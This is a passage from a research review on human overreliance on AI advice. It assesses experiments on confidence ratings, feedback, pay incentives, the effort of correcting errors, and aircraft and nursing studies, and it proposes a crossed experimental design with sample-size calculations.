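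Ma and colleagues then tested the training session with 117 other people. The 57 people in the training group made 20 predictions without AI. After each one, they saw the correct answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. Everyone then judged 20 more profiles, rating their confidence before they saw the AI's prediction and its confidence.

The training improved calibration and reduced underreliance, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. Trained people more often followed the answer given with more confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide, but led to more errors when the AI was wrong but confident, or right but unsure. Some of the benefit may have come from practice, since the training group saw the correct answers to 20 extra profiles and was already more accurate than the untrained group before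 seeing any advice.

Conversely, people's use of AI can apparently change without any improvement in how well they judge themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, reports that feedback about their own thinking reduced how much people offloaded work to a chatbot. Yet people who received it did not predict their own test scores significantly more accurately than other groups, and their confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Offloading is not the same as overreliance, because it includes work that the chatbot does correctly.

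### Rating before or after the advice

A confidence rating given before the advice reflects the person's own view, but it may also anchor them. Someone who has just said they are 90% sure may be reluctant to change their answer. That would protect them from wrong advice but also make them reject more correct advice. Someone who has just admitted to being unsure may find it easier to accept the advice.

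A confidence rating given after the advice also reflects the advice. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, people were generally more confident after receiving advice, and their confidence rose more when the advice came from an algorithm than when it came from other people. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) measured people's confidence before, during and after they worked with an AI. Their confidence moved towards the AI's and could stay there after they stopped working with it. Telling them whether each answer was correct reduced this effect.

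Advice can raise confidence even when it makes people less accurate. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people said they didn't know the answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it. Their accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it. If wrong advice removes the doubt that a confidence prompt is meant to bring out, asking for a rating afterwards may do little good.

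Confidence ratings given after advice can still be useful. When Kokje and colleagues showed people advice that contradicted their first answer, people were more confident after correctly rejecting the advice than after wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting it. However, they were no more confident after correctly accepting the advice than after making an error. Low confidence after advice could therefore mean that someone had just made a mistake or just corrected one.

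The noisy-image study used concurrent advice, so a "high" rating could mean that the image was clear, that the AI was confident, or both.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested confidence ratings after advice more directly. They asked 108 people to choose which of two meals was better for the blood sugar of someone with diabetes. Participants answered each of 20 questions alone, answered again after seeing the AI's choice, and then had a third chance to answer with one of six aids. Eighteen of them had to rate both their own confidence and the AI's at this last stage.

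The aids had plenty of overreliance to reduce, since people across all six groups abandoned 94 of the 203 correct first answers that the AI contradicted. But the ratings did not significantly improve accuracy or help people distinguish right advice from wrong. Chen and colleagues report that the ratings increased "engagement", but their figures appear to be the share of answers that people changed. If so, the 18 people changed about 26 of their 360 answers after seeing the AI's choice and only about two after giving the ratings. One participant said they had already made up their mind by then.

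This experiment is a weak test of confidence prompts because people gave the ratings so late and no group had a third chance to answer without an aid. With only 18 people, it could also have missed a modest benefit.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some AI users to rate their confidence and others not to, with everything else the same. One may exist, but the closest experiments all lack part of the comparison. Li and colleagues compared people who rated their confidence with people who did not, as did Double and Birney, but neither team gave them AI advice. Ma and colleagues gave AI advice but asked everyone to rate their confidence. Chen and colleagues gave other aids to the groups that did not rate their confidence.

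Asking people how confident they are is not enough to prevent overreliance. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments rated their confidence before talking to the chatbot, and many still gave up correct answers they had been very sure of.

A prompt might work better with feedback, which shows people whether their confidence was justified. Participants in the noisy-image study had both for all 256 images, so the whole experiment resembled Ma and colleagues' training. That training made people less likely to reject good advice, but it did not clearly make them less likely to follow bad advice.

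## Stakes, pay and the effort of checking

Whether an AI's answer is worth reconsidering depends partly on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. In most experiments the consequences for participants are minor, so critics can say that the results don't generalize to hospitals or courts.

Experimenters can study high stakes in several ways. They can describe serious consequences in a story, for example by asking people to imagine identifying enemy aircraft. They can pay people for accuracy or fine them for mistakes. Or they can study people who face real consequences, such as employees who could lose their jobs. Stories and small payments are much easier to arrange, so most laboratory studies use one or both.

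### When checking is worth the effort

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a simple model to show how pay and effort affect reliance. A person can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own, which takes effort. If they care only about their own reward, they should accept the AI's answer when:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

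Suppose a right answer earns 5 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and working out an answer takes effort that the person values at 1 penny. Avoiding that effort is worth giving up 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percentage points, of accuracy. Someone who would be right 90% of the time should therefore accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. If the reward rises to 50 pence, avoiding the effort is worth only 2 points, and the AI has to be right at least 88% of the time.

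By this account, people can overrely on an AI without misjudging it. They know they would do better alone but don't think the improvement is worth the work. This is different from favouring advice because it comes from a machine, although both produce the same errors.

The model also predicts that a larger reward won't help if people can't do better than the AI, or don't realise that they can, because they have no reason to reject its advice. Pay should also make little difference when checking takes almost no effort, because people should catch mistakes even for a small reward. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers some support for this second prediction. In one of its experiments, explanations that made the AI's mistakes obvious reduced average overreliance to 0%, though this result was exploratory.

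### Paying for each correct answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that money reduces overreliance. In this study, which The Next Web described, people with an AI rarely admitted that they didn't know an answer. The researchers chose six questions that their AI almost always got wrong, all about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform.

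In three of the experiments, with about 2,500 people in total, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to gain 10 cents for each right answer, lose 10 cents for each wrong one, and earn nothing for declining to answer. In two of these experiments, people with access to the AI saw the AI's advice only if they asked for it. Those with money at stake asked less often, on average 4.9 times rather than 5.4 in one experiment and 4.5 rather than 5.3 in the other. They also answered more questions correctly, 17% rather than 10% in the one and 16% rather than 11% in the other.

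In the last of the three experiments, the advice appeared automatically. Having money at stake doubled the share of correct answers among people with the AI, from 7% to 14%, but people without the AI got 27% right either way. If the payments had simply led people to look up the answers elsewhere, people without the AI should have improved too. They improved slightly in the first experiment, from 28% to 33%, but not in the other two.

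Most of the harm remained despite the payments. In the last experiment, people with the AI and money at stake got 14% of questions right, left 7% blank and got 79% wrong. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions, which is worse than leaving every question blank. The equivalent loss for people without the AI was about 4 cents.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports a similar pattern in three experiments with 1,372 people, who solved reasoning problems with an optional AI assistant. In the first experiment, a faulty AI lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. In the third, payments for each item combined with feedback changed overall performance, but the faulty AI still lowered accuracy. Because people received the payments and feedback together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

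*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites earlier work as showing that larger payments reduce overreliance. But in its own study, offering AI-assisted raters a bonus for accuracy did not significantly reduce overreliance or improve overall accuracy.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues' model suggests that paying for correct answers can leave people with too little reason to do their own work, since copying a correct AI earns the same reward. They therefore tested a bonus for answers that people worked out themselves.

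The 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 images like those in the noisy-image study. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or moved to another screen to choose their own. Because of the time limit, working independently on one image left less time for the others.

One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had chosen the answer themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had chosen the answer themselves on an image where the AI was unsure.

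| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer, on images where the AI does better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted the AI's answer, on images where people do better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accuracy on images where the AI does better | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Accuracy on images where people do better | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Overall accuracy | 64% | 63% | 65% |

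Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer much less often, but this partly reflects which button they pressed rather than whose answer they used. With a bonus on every image, people accepted far fewer of the AI's good answers, yet they became slightly more accurate on the same images. Many had probably remembered the AI's answer and entered it themselves to collect the bonus, as some participants admitted doing. Holstein and colleagues found that 45% of this group's behaviour fitted the pattern, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Not all of it was necessarily copying, because people who solve an image themselves will often reach the AI's answer too.

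The targeted bonus looks more useful, because it raised accuracy by about seven points where people do better than the AI. It also increased mental effort, and people finished fewer images. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Holstein and colleagues report this gain as statistically significant, but groups of 60 people would normally be far too small to establish a difference of that size.

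### Bonuses that people could lose

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, tried to create pressure by telling participants that mistakes would reduce a bonus, since people tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. As in Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing advice from an AI. The AI was wrong about half the time, and participants never learned the right answers.

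One group expected fixed pay, while the other could lose part of a bonus on each of 16 reviews. On the eight "high-stakes" reviews, each error took $0.80 from a possible bonus of $2. On the other eight, each error took $0.10 from a possible bonus of $1.

People in the high-stakes condition switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one more often than people on fixed pay did. Relative AI reliance measures this behavior. When the AI was wrong, the high-stakes and fixed-pay groups kept their correct answers about equally often. People in the low-stakes condition kept fewer of their correct answers than people on fixed pay did.

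Haduong and Smith conclude that high stakes reduced overreliance, but the improvement they cite is that participants accepted correct advice more often, which is a reduction in underreliance. Overreliance was lower with high stakes than with low stakes, but mainly because the low-stakes bonus had increased it. Compared with fixed pay, the larger penalty under high stakes did not make participants less likely to follow wrong advice.

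The effects were also tiny, with rank-biserial correlations of about 0.02. If you compared one random observation from the high-stakes condition with one from the fixed-pay group, the high-stakes one would be higher only about two percentage points more often than it would be lower. With 85 people, a difference that small could reach significance only if the tests treated each person's many decisions as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

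Those 85 people remained after strict filtering. Across this experiment and a second one, Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of submissions because people had failed attention checks, been distracted or used AI to answer written questions. They needed to remove careless work, but people who work carefully enough to pass may respond to pressure differently from those who don't.

The task also limits the conclusions, because participants were right 48% of the time on fixed pay and 49% with money at stake, about the same as guessing. More effort can't protect people from AI mistakes they have no way of recognising. Someone who guessed on all eight high-stakes reviews would also have had only about a one-in-seven chance of keeping any of the $2. Everyone eventually received the same total of $10, so the groups differed only in what they thought they could lose.

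The second experiment, with 76 people, added highlighting to show which words had influenced the AI. High stakes no longer produced a significant increase in correct switching. People in the low-stakes condition again kept significantly fewer correct answers than people on fixed pay. Haduong and Smith suspect that the highlighting was too persuasive. It often marked words with no obvious connection to whether a review was genuine, such as "is".

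A small bonus may therefore be worse than none, at least on a task that people can't do. Haduong and Smith suggest that people in the low-stakes condition were less cautious because they would keep some of the bonus even if they got everything wrong. But people on fixed pay had even less to lose, so this can't explain why they kept more of their correct answers than the low-stakes group did.

### The effort of correcting a mistake

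The largest randomised test of pay and effort is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite and which appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

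Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the others. The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven suggestions, four of which were wrong.

Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The researchers independently assigned half the participants to a condition in which they could win a £0.75 bonus by being among the most accurate 10%, so the effect of each condition could be estimated.

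The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, but it was a weak incentive. If careful checking had raised someone's chance of winning from 10% to 20%, their expected pay would have risen by 7.5 pence, on top of a fixed £1.95. By contrast, participants in the film experiments gained or lost money on every question.

Knowledge may have been a bigger obstacle than motivation. People caught 82% of the errors where the AI had misspelled a figure and about 77% of those where it had taken a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. A larger bonus might persuade people to compare two numbers again, but it won't give them the knowledge of emissions reporting they need to catch that last kind of error.

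When people had to type the right figure, they marked fewer suggestions as incorrect. They accepted more wrong suggestions, so overreliance increased, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and the requirement had no effect on accuracy in a statistical model that adjusted for other differences.

Extra effort made people more reluctant to reject the AI's figures, whether right or wrong, so it is misleading to say that it made them worse at the task. If the AI had been right on 95% of the tables, the same reluctance might have improved accuracy, because people would have had many more correct figures to leave alone. Even then, it could have been harmful overall if missed errors did more harm than false alarms.

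Pay and effort can act separately because they affect different parts of the decision. A bonus gives people a reason to look for mistakes, but it may change nothing if they are already looking as carefully as they can. The typing requirement makes it harder to act on a mistake after finding it. Someone who can't find the right figure may mark the AI's figure as correct to avoid leaving the box empty, even if they are fairly sure it is wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

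The first three suggestions had no meaningful effect on how people treated the later ones, even when all three were wrong. This is evidence that an AI's early mistakes don't always make people suspicious, though participants may not have noticed the mistakes.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People with negative attitudes caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes a week before the task, so the task couldn't have influenced them. But only 1,230 of the participants had completed that survey. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign attitudes, so sceptical people may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Their advantage also depended on the AI being wrong more than half the time.

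### Imaginary aircraft and future officers

The stakes in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) were fictional. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

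Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. They gave each person a single score that combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest.

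This fits the prediction, but switching was not always overreliance, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants also averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would give 50%, so many had good reason to accept help. The top of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

The description of the adviser had a smaller effect. People switched about 1.7 percentage points more often when told that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training" than when told it was still being tested and trained. People who did well in practice switched less often. After AI advice, those who got no practice questions right switched more than 25% of the time, compared with about 18% for those with a perfect score.

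Horowitz and Kahn's results don't show how stakes affect reliance, because everyone read the same kind of military story. To test that, they would have needed another group to do the same task with a harmless story, such as sorting model aircraft for a museum. Misidentifying a plane also had no consequences for anyone.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the AI was right, and the comparison group in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison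 group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. This is probably weak evidence that the cadets, who were less prone to overreliance, were no more prone to underreliance. The number of trials suggests that the analysis included nearly every easier aircraft with AI advice, not only those where the AI and the participant disagreed. Many of the "rejections" therefore seem to be cases where participants kept their answer because the AI had agreed with it.

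The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was, as one would hope of people who may have to use such systems. The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public switched about 11.5% of the time in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI on average, yet neither AI background nor views of AI significantly predicted whether a person followed wrong advice. The cadets also scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the public. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

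The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. The cadets received a small amount of course credit for finishing, regardless of their accuracy. They may have taken the task more seriously because they expected to make similar decisions one day, but their answers had no more real consequences than the public's did.

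### Does serious work make people more careful?

The film experiments partly support the common assumption that laboratory experiments overstate overreliance because participants have little to lose. When a mistake cost money, people consulted the AI less and repeated fewer of its errors. The payments were small, so larger ones might have had a larger effect. However, bonuses did not reduce overreliance in the experiments by Beck and colleagues or in *Human-AI Complementarity*, and Haduong and Smith found that incentives protected people from wrong advice no better than fixed pay did.

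The opposite argument is that laboratories understate the problem because serious work brings pressure and responsibility. Haduong and Smith cite a study by Gazit and colleagues in which responsibility made managers less likely to rely on AI appropriately, but that study asked managers about their behaviour instead of observing their decisions. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. That caution could reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

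The best-supported claim is that paying people for each correct answer can reduce overreliance somewhat, if nothing else changes and they are able to do better than the AI. Experiments with flat pay may therefore overstate overreliance. But a workplace nearly always differs from a laboratory in other ways too. In the model used by Holstein and colleagues, whether people check depends on the effort divided by the reward and penalty. If people lose ten times as much by making a mistake but checking also takes ten times as much work, they have no more reason to check than before. For example, rejecting an AI's recommendation on a loan might require a written justification, while accepting it takes one click.

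A decision can also be serious for one person and not for another. A wrong diagnosis may be disastrous for a patient but have little effect on the doctor, especially if nobody discovers the error. An employee who wrongly overrides the AI may also be blamed more than one who wrongly follows it, which would make following it safer for the employee.

None of these experiments tested such pressures. Even the studies of radiologists and pathologists used cases that did not affect any patient's treatment. There is therefore no good basis for adjusting laboratory rates of overreliance up or down for serious work in general. Applying those rates to a particular hospital or bank would require knowing what its staff gain by catching an error, how much work that takes, and what happens to them if they wrongly overrule the AI.

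## An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers would have to vary the familiarity of the task, the confidence prompt and the feedback in one experiment to find out which of them protected people from overreliance in the noisy-image study. Nobody seems to have done so, and none of the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed randomised feedback. But the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, which combined three features in eight groups, shows that such an experiment is practical.

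### The design

In a fully crossed experiment, every combination of features has its own group. Three features that are each present or absent make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups, and a computer assigns each participant to one of them at random.

Half the participants sort photographs of everyday objects into 16 categories. The others sort photographs of moths into 16 species, with a labelled chart beside the image. The researchers first test the images on other people and adjust the noise in them until people working alone get about 80% right on both tasks.

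Everyone then classifies 50 images with an AI's advice on screen from the start. The AI is right on 40 of them, which makes it as accurate as the participants, so nobody can justify always following it on the grounds that it is more accurate. Each block of five images contains one of its ten errors, at a random position. The errors need a visible pattern, such as paler shading on most of the wrong answers, or participants would have nothing to learn from feedback.

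All participants learn at the start that the AI is 80% accurate, so people without feedback don't have to guess how good it is. But feedback can then help only by showing people when the AI fails, so the experiment might underestimate the value of feedback.

After each answer, half the participants see the correct category for two seconds and the others see a blank screen for the same time. Half submit their answers with one of three confidence buttons, and the others use a single "submit" button. Everyone earns the same small bonus for each correct answer.

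Control groups classify the same images without the AI. Each of the eight groups needs its own control, because feedback could teach people about moths and a confidence prompt could make them more careful, even without advice. The main score is the share of the AI's ten wrong answers that match the participant's final answer. The controls show how often people would have given those answers anyway.

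### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "low" means close to the rate in the control group, and "high" means well above it.

| Group | Familiarity protects people | The prompt protects people | Feedback protects people | Any one of the three is enough | The bias is general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, feedback, prompt | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Objects, feedback, no prompt | Low | High | Low | Low | High |
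| Objects, no feedback, prompt | Low | Low | High | Low | High |
| Objects, no feedback, no prompt | Low | High | High | Low | High |
| Moths, feedback, prompt | High | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Moths, feedback, no prompt | High | High | Low | Low | High |
| Moths, no feedback, prompt | High | Low | High | Low | High |
| Moths, no feedback, no prompt | High | High | High | High | High |

If any one of the three features is enough to prevent overreliance, only the last group, which has none of them, will overrely much on the AI. Removing one feature at a time would then change nothing. If people need all three features, only the first group, which has them all, will have a low overreliance score.

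Real results would probably be less clear-cut. Suppose people follow 30% of the wrong advice with all three features and 45% with none, while people working alone give the same wrong answers 5% of the time. The features would have removed 15 points of overreliance and left 25, so each side could claim some support. To prevent this, both sides should agree beforehand on which results would count against them. For example, supporters of the design view might accept that they were wrong if the group with all three features scored more than 20 points above its control, and supporters of the general view might do the same if that group scored within five points of its control.

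### How many people it needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Wharton (2021), in guidelines on sample size, describes 80% as a frequent benchmark. To compare two groups when each person sees one piece of wrong advice, the usual approximation is:

People per group = 7.85 × [*p* × (1 − *p*) + *q* × (1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the two rates of overreliance. The 7.85 comes from requiring 80% power and accepting a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. Telling 30% from 45% requires 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225, or about 160 people per group.

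Testing whether one feature matters more when another is missing takes more people. Suppose that overreliance is 45% among people who classify moths without feedback, and 30% in the other three combinations of task and feedback. Removing feedback then adds 15 points with moths and nothing with objects. Statisticians call this difference between two effects an interaction. Its estimate contains the random error of all four cells, so the formula has to include all four:

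People per cell = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225 = 306

The total rises from 320 people in two groups to 1,224 in four cells.

Showing each person ten pieces of wrong advice reduces these numbers, but not by a factor of ten. Someone who follows one wrong answer is more likely to follow another, so ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of ten people. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.3, the required number is multiplied by:

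[1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3] ÷ 10 = 0.37

That reduces the number of participants per cell from 306 to about 113. Doubling the number of errors to 20 would reduce it only to about 103, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between people.

In the full design, each of these four cells contains two groups, one with the confidence prompt and one without. If the prompt makes no difference, about 57 people per group are enough. The pattern is hardest to detect if overreliance rises only when all three features are missing. By the same method, that takes about 222 people per group, or 1,776 in all. The control groups can be smaller, because outcomes vary less from person to person when the rate is near 5% than when it is near 30%. About 50 people in each would give similar precision, bringing the total to nearly 2,200. That is a large experiment, though smaller than Beck and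 colleagues' greenhouse gas study.

The formula is an approximation. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a guide from a Cambridge research unit, shows how to check such figures by generating random data for many imaginary studies and counting how many produce a significant result.

### Why small studies of interactions settle little

Zhang and colleagues' study of short and long sessions had about a dozen people in each of four groups, and each person saw ten wrong predictions. With the rates assumed above, a study of that size would detect the 15-point interaction only about 15% of the time, so a non-significant result would be very little evidence against the interaction.

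A significant result would also mislead, by overstating the effect. In a study that small, an estimate has to reach about 32 points to be significant, more than twice the true effect. Baranger (2019) warns in *Interaction analyses* that small samples tend to overestimate interactions for this reason, and advises against using their results to choose the sample size of the next study.

The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that removing feedback has no effect on people who classify objects. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, detecting a 70% reduction in an effect takes four times as many people per cell as detecting the original effect. If removing feedback caused a 15-point rise with moths and a 4.5-point rise with objects, this experiment would need about 235 people per cell, compared with 113 if the effect disappeared with objects.

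*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives a more general rule. The estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate for a main effect (the average effect of one feature). Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many.

Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by testing each effect separately, which Data Colada calls bad reasoning. Suppose removing feedback raises overreliance by 12 points with moths, which is statistically significant, and by 10 points with objects, which falls just short of significance. Concluding that feedback matters only for unfamiliar tasks would be a mistake, because the two effects are almost the same.

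### Further choices and what they cost

The researchers should report overreliance for each of the AI's ten errors as well as the average. If feedback teaches people when to trust the AI, the groups with and without feedback should start at about the same level of overreliance and then separate. However, each person gives only one answer per error, so with 222 people in a group, the overreliance rate for a single error has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Comparing the first five errors with the last five is therefore more reliable than interpreting each change from one error to the next.

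A final block of 25 images without feedback would test whether the learning lasts, though only over a few minutes. If people who had received feedback begin to follow more wrong advice, they may have depended on constant correction. They may also be tired or bored, because the block makes the session 50% longer. The groups that never had feedback would show how much of the change came from tiredness or boredom.

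The AI in this design is wrong on one image in five, which may be too often for people to become complacent. To test this, the researchers could add a group that has all three features but an AI that makes only one mistake, near the end, and compare it with the original group on that image. Each person in the new group would see only one error, so repeated errors could no longer reduce the number of people needed. Detecting a difference between 30% and 45% would take about 160 people in the new group.

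The rare-error group's results would also be hard to interpret, because its AI is right 98% of the time and following it is usually sensible. The researchers would need to place the AI's mistake on an image that almost everyone gets right without help.

Researchers should also choose their measure of reliance in advance. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues planned two measures of how far students relied on the chatbot: how far their confidence moved and whether they switched answers. Confidence moved significantly more with the assistant that had always been right than with the one that had been right half the time, but the difference in answer switching was not significant. A researcher who chose between the measures after seeing the results could have reported either conclusion.

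The result can also depend on the scale. Suppose that removing feedback raises overreliance from 10% to 20% with objects and from 40% to 55% with moths. In percentage points, the effect is larger with moths. But the odds of following wrong advice rise by a factor of 2.25 with objects and only 1.83 with moths, so an analysis of odds would find a larger effect with objects. Data Colada describes this problem in logit regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes. The drawback of committing to one score and one scale is that if the choice turns out to be poor, any better analysis has to count as exploratory.

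### Sampling many designs

Each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. Adding workload, pay and the timing of advice to the three features above would bring the total to 64, and the experiment would still test only one level of AI accuracy and one session length.

*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* proposes a different approach, called integrative experiment design. Researchers first list every feature that might matter and treat each possible experiment as a point in a "design space". With 20 yes-or-no features, the space contains more than a million experiments. The researchers run a sample and build a model to predict the results of the rest. They can then test its predictions on new points and use the errors to decide where to sample next.

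In a study of automation bias, one small group might classify moths with a 95% accurate AI, a bonus and delayed feedback, while another might classify objects with a 70% accurate AI and no feedback. Each group would be too small to be informative alone, but with a fixed total number of participants, testing many different conditions usually gives better estimates of how the factors interact than repeating a few conditions many times.

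Alsobay and colleagues used this approach to study punishment in cooperation games. They ran each of the first 320 conditions once, fitted a model to the results and used it to predict 20 new comparisons. The model explained about half of the variation in the new results. None of 553 human forecasters did better, and academics did no better than lay people. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk to one another. The cost and force of the punishment, which researchers had studied heavily, hardly mattered. These findings are a reason to be cautious about any short list of causes that researchers draw up after seeing a result, including the three for the noisy-image study.

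*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* also describes a study in which Baribault and colleagues tested whether cues that people can't consciously see affect their behaviour. They randomly varied 16 features across nearly 5,000 tiny experiments and found an effect only where people could see the cue. Researchers who varied automation bias experiments in the same way might find that the bias appears only in one region of the design space, or nearly everywhere.

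In *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) try to answer several objections. Olsson and Galesic ask where the list of features comes from, since a list based on past studies will miss whatever those studies missed. Primbs and colleagues add that anyone who dislikes a result could blame a missing feature. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that researchers can add a feature when apparently identical experiments give different results, and that ordinary experiments have the same weakness. The reply is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem. If every experiment in the sample used a single task, for example, the results wouldn't reveal that workload mattered.

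*Representative design*, by Holleman, Dhami and colleagues, disputes the claim that researchers have no realistic alternative to testing one idea at a time. Their alternative, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced about 70 years ago, is to sample situations from the environment to which the results should apply. A researcher studying bank lending would use real loan applications and the errors that the bank's AI makes. This avoids wasting participants on combinations that never occur. However, Almaatouq and colleagues point out that unusual conditions can be worth testing because designers could create them. Perhaps few hospitals ask doctors for a confidence rating and then show them the right answer, but a hospital could build such a system if it worked.

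Other critics want theories that explain why something happens, and a model with many interacting features may not explain this. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that they put accurate prediction ahead of a sense of understanding. That would suit a hospital choosing an interface, but might disappoint someone who wants to know whether people don't look at the evidence or look at it and doubt themselves.

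Cost is another obstacle. *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* estimates that one integrative project might cost $2 million, compared with tens of millions for decades of separate studies. This rough estimate assumes that the project covers the right features. *The future of experimental design* (2024) criticises the proposal for neglecting the diversity of participants. This matters especially for automation bias, because researchers can recruit thousands of crowd workers but can't randomly assign them ten years' experience of reading X-rays.

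### Testing professionals with good and bad AI

Joint Activity Testing, which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods developed at Ohio State University in 2020, tests a tool with the people who would use it. The researchers give them a series of increasingly difficult cases, including some where the AI performs well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. They report the results for each kind of case separately, because an average can hide a rare but dangerous failure.

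In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Depending on the condition, they saw no AI output, a predicted risk of an emergency, highlighted notes on the patient's data, or both.

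Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Each percentage is the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap in concern between emergency and non-emergency patients when people worked without AI. A fall of 100% means that a misleading prediction shifted concern by as much as that gap.

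Participants got some of their worst results on cases they handled easily without AI, so lack of skill can't explain those results. According to Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the AI's prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had, even when the data in the notes didn't support the prediction.

This is strong evidence that a wrong prediction can mislead people with relevant training. It doesn't show how often that would happen on a ward, because the researchers deliberately included cases where the AI failed. Nearly all the participants were students, and most of the laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants. Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that their method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone, and requires considerable expertise.

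Joint Activity Testing can show a hospital that a tool is dangerous when it fails, but a test like this one can't identify the cause, because it doesn't vary features such as feedback or the confidence prompt. Researchers could combine it with a crossed design by randomly assigning nurses to receive feedback, the prompt, both, or neither. The 462 participants would make four groups of about 115, just enough to detect the 15-point interaction described above. But each nurse would have to judge ten cases with misleading predictions, as well as enough cases with good ones to make the AI worth consulting.
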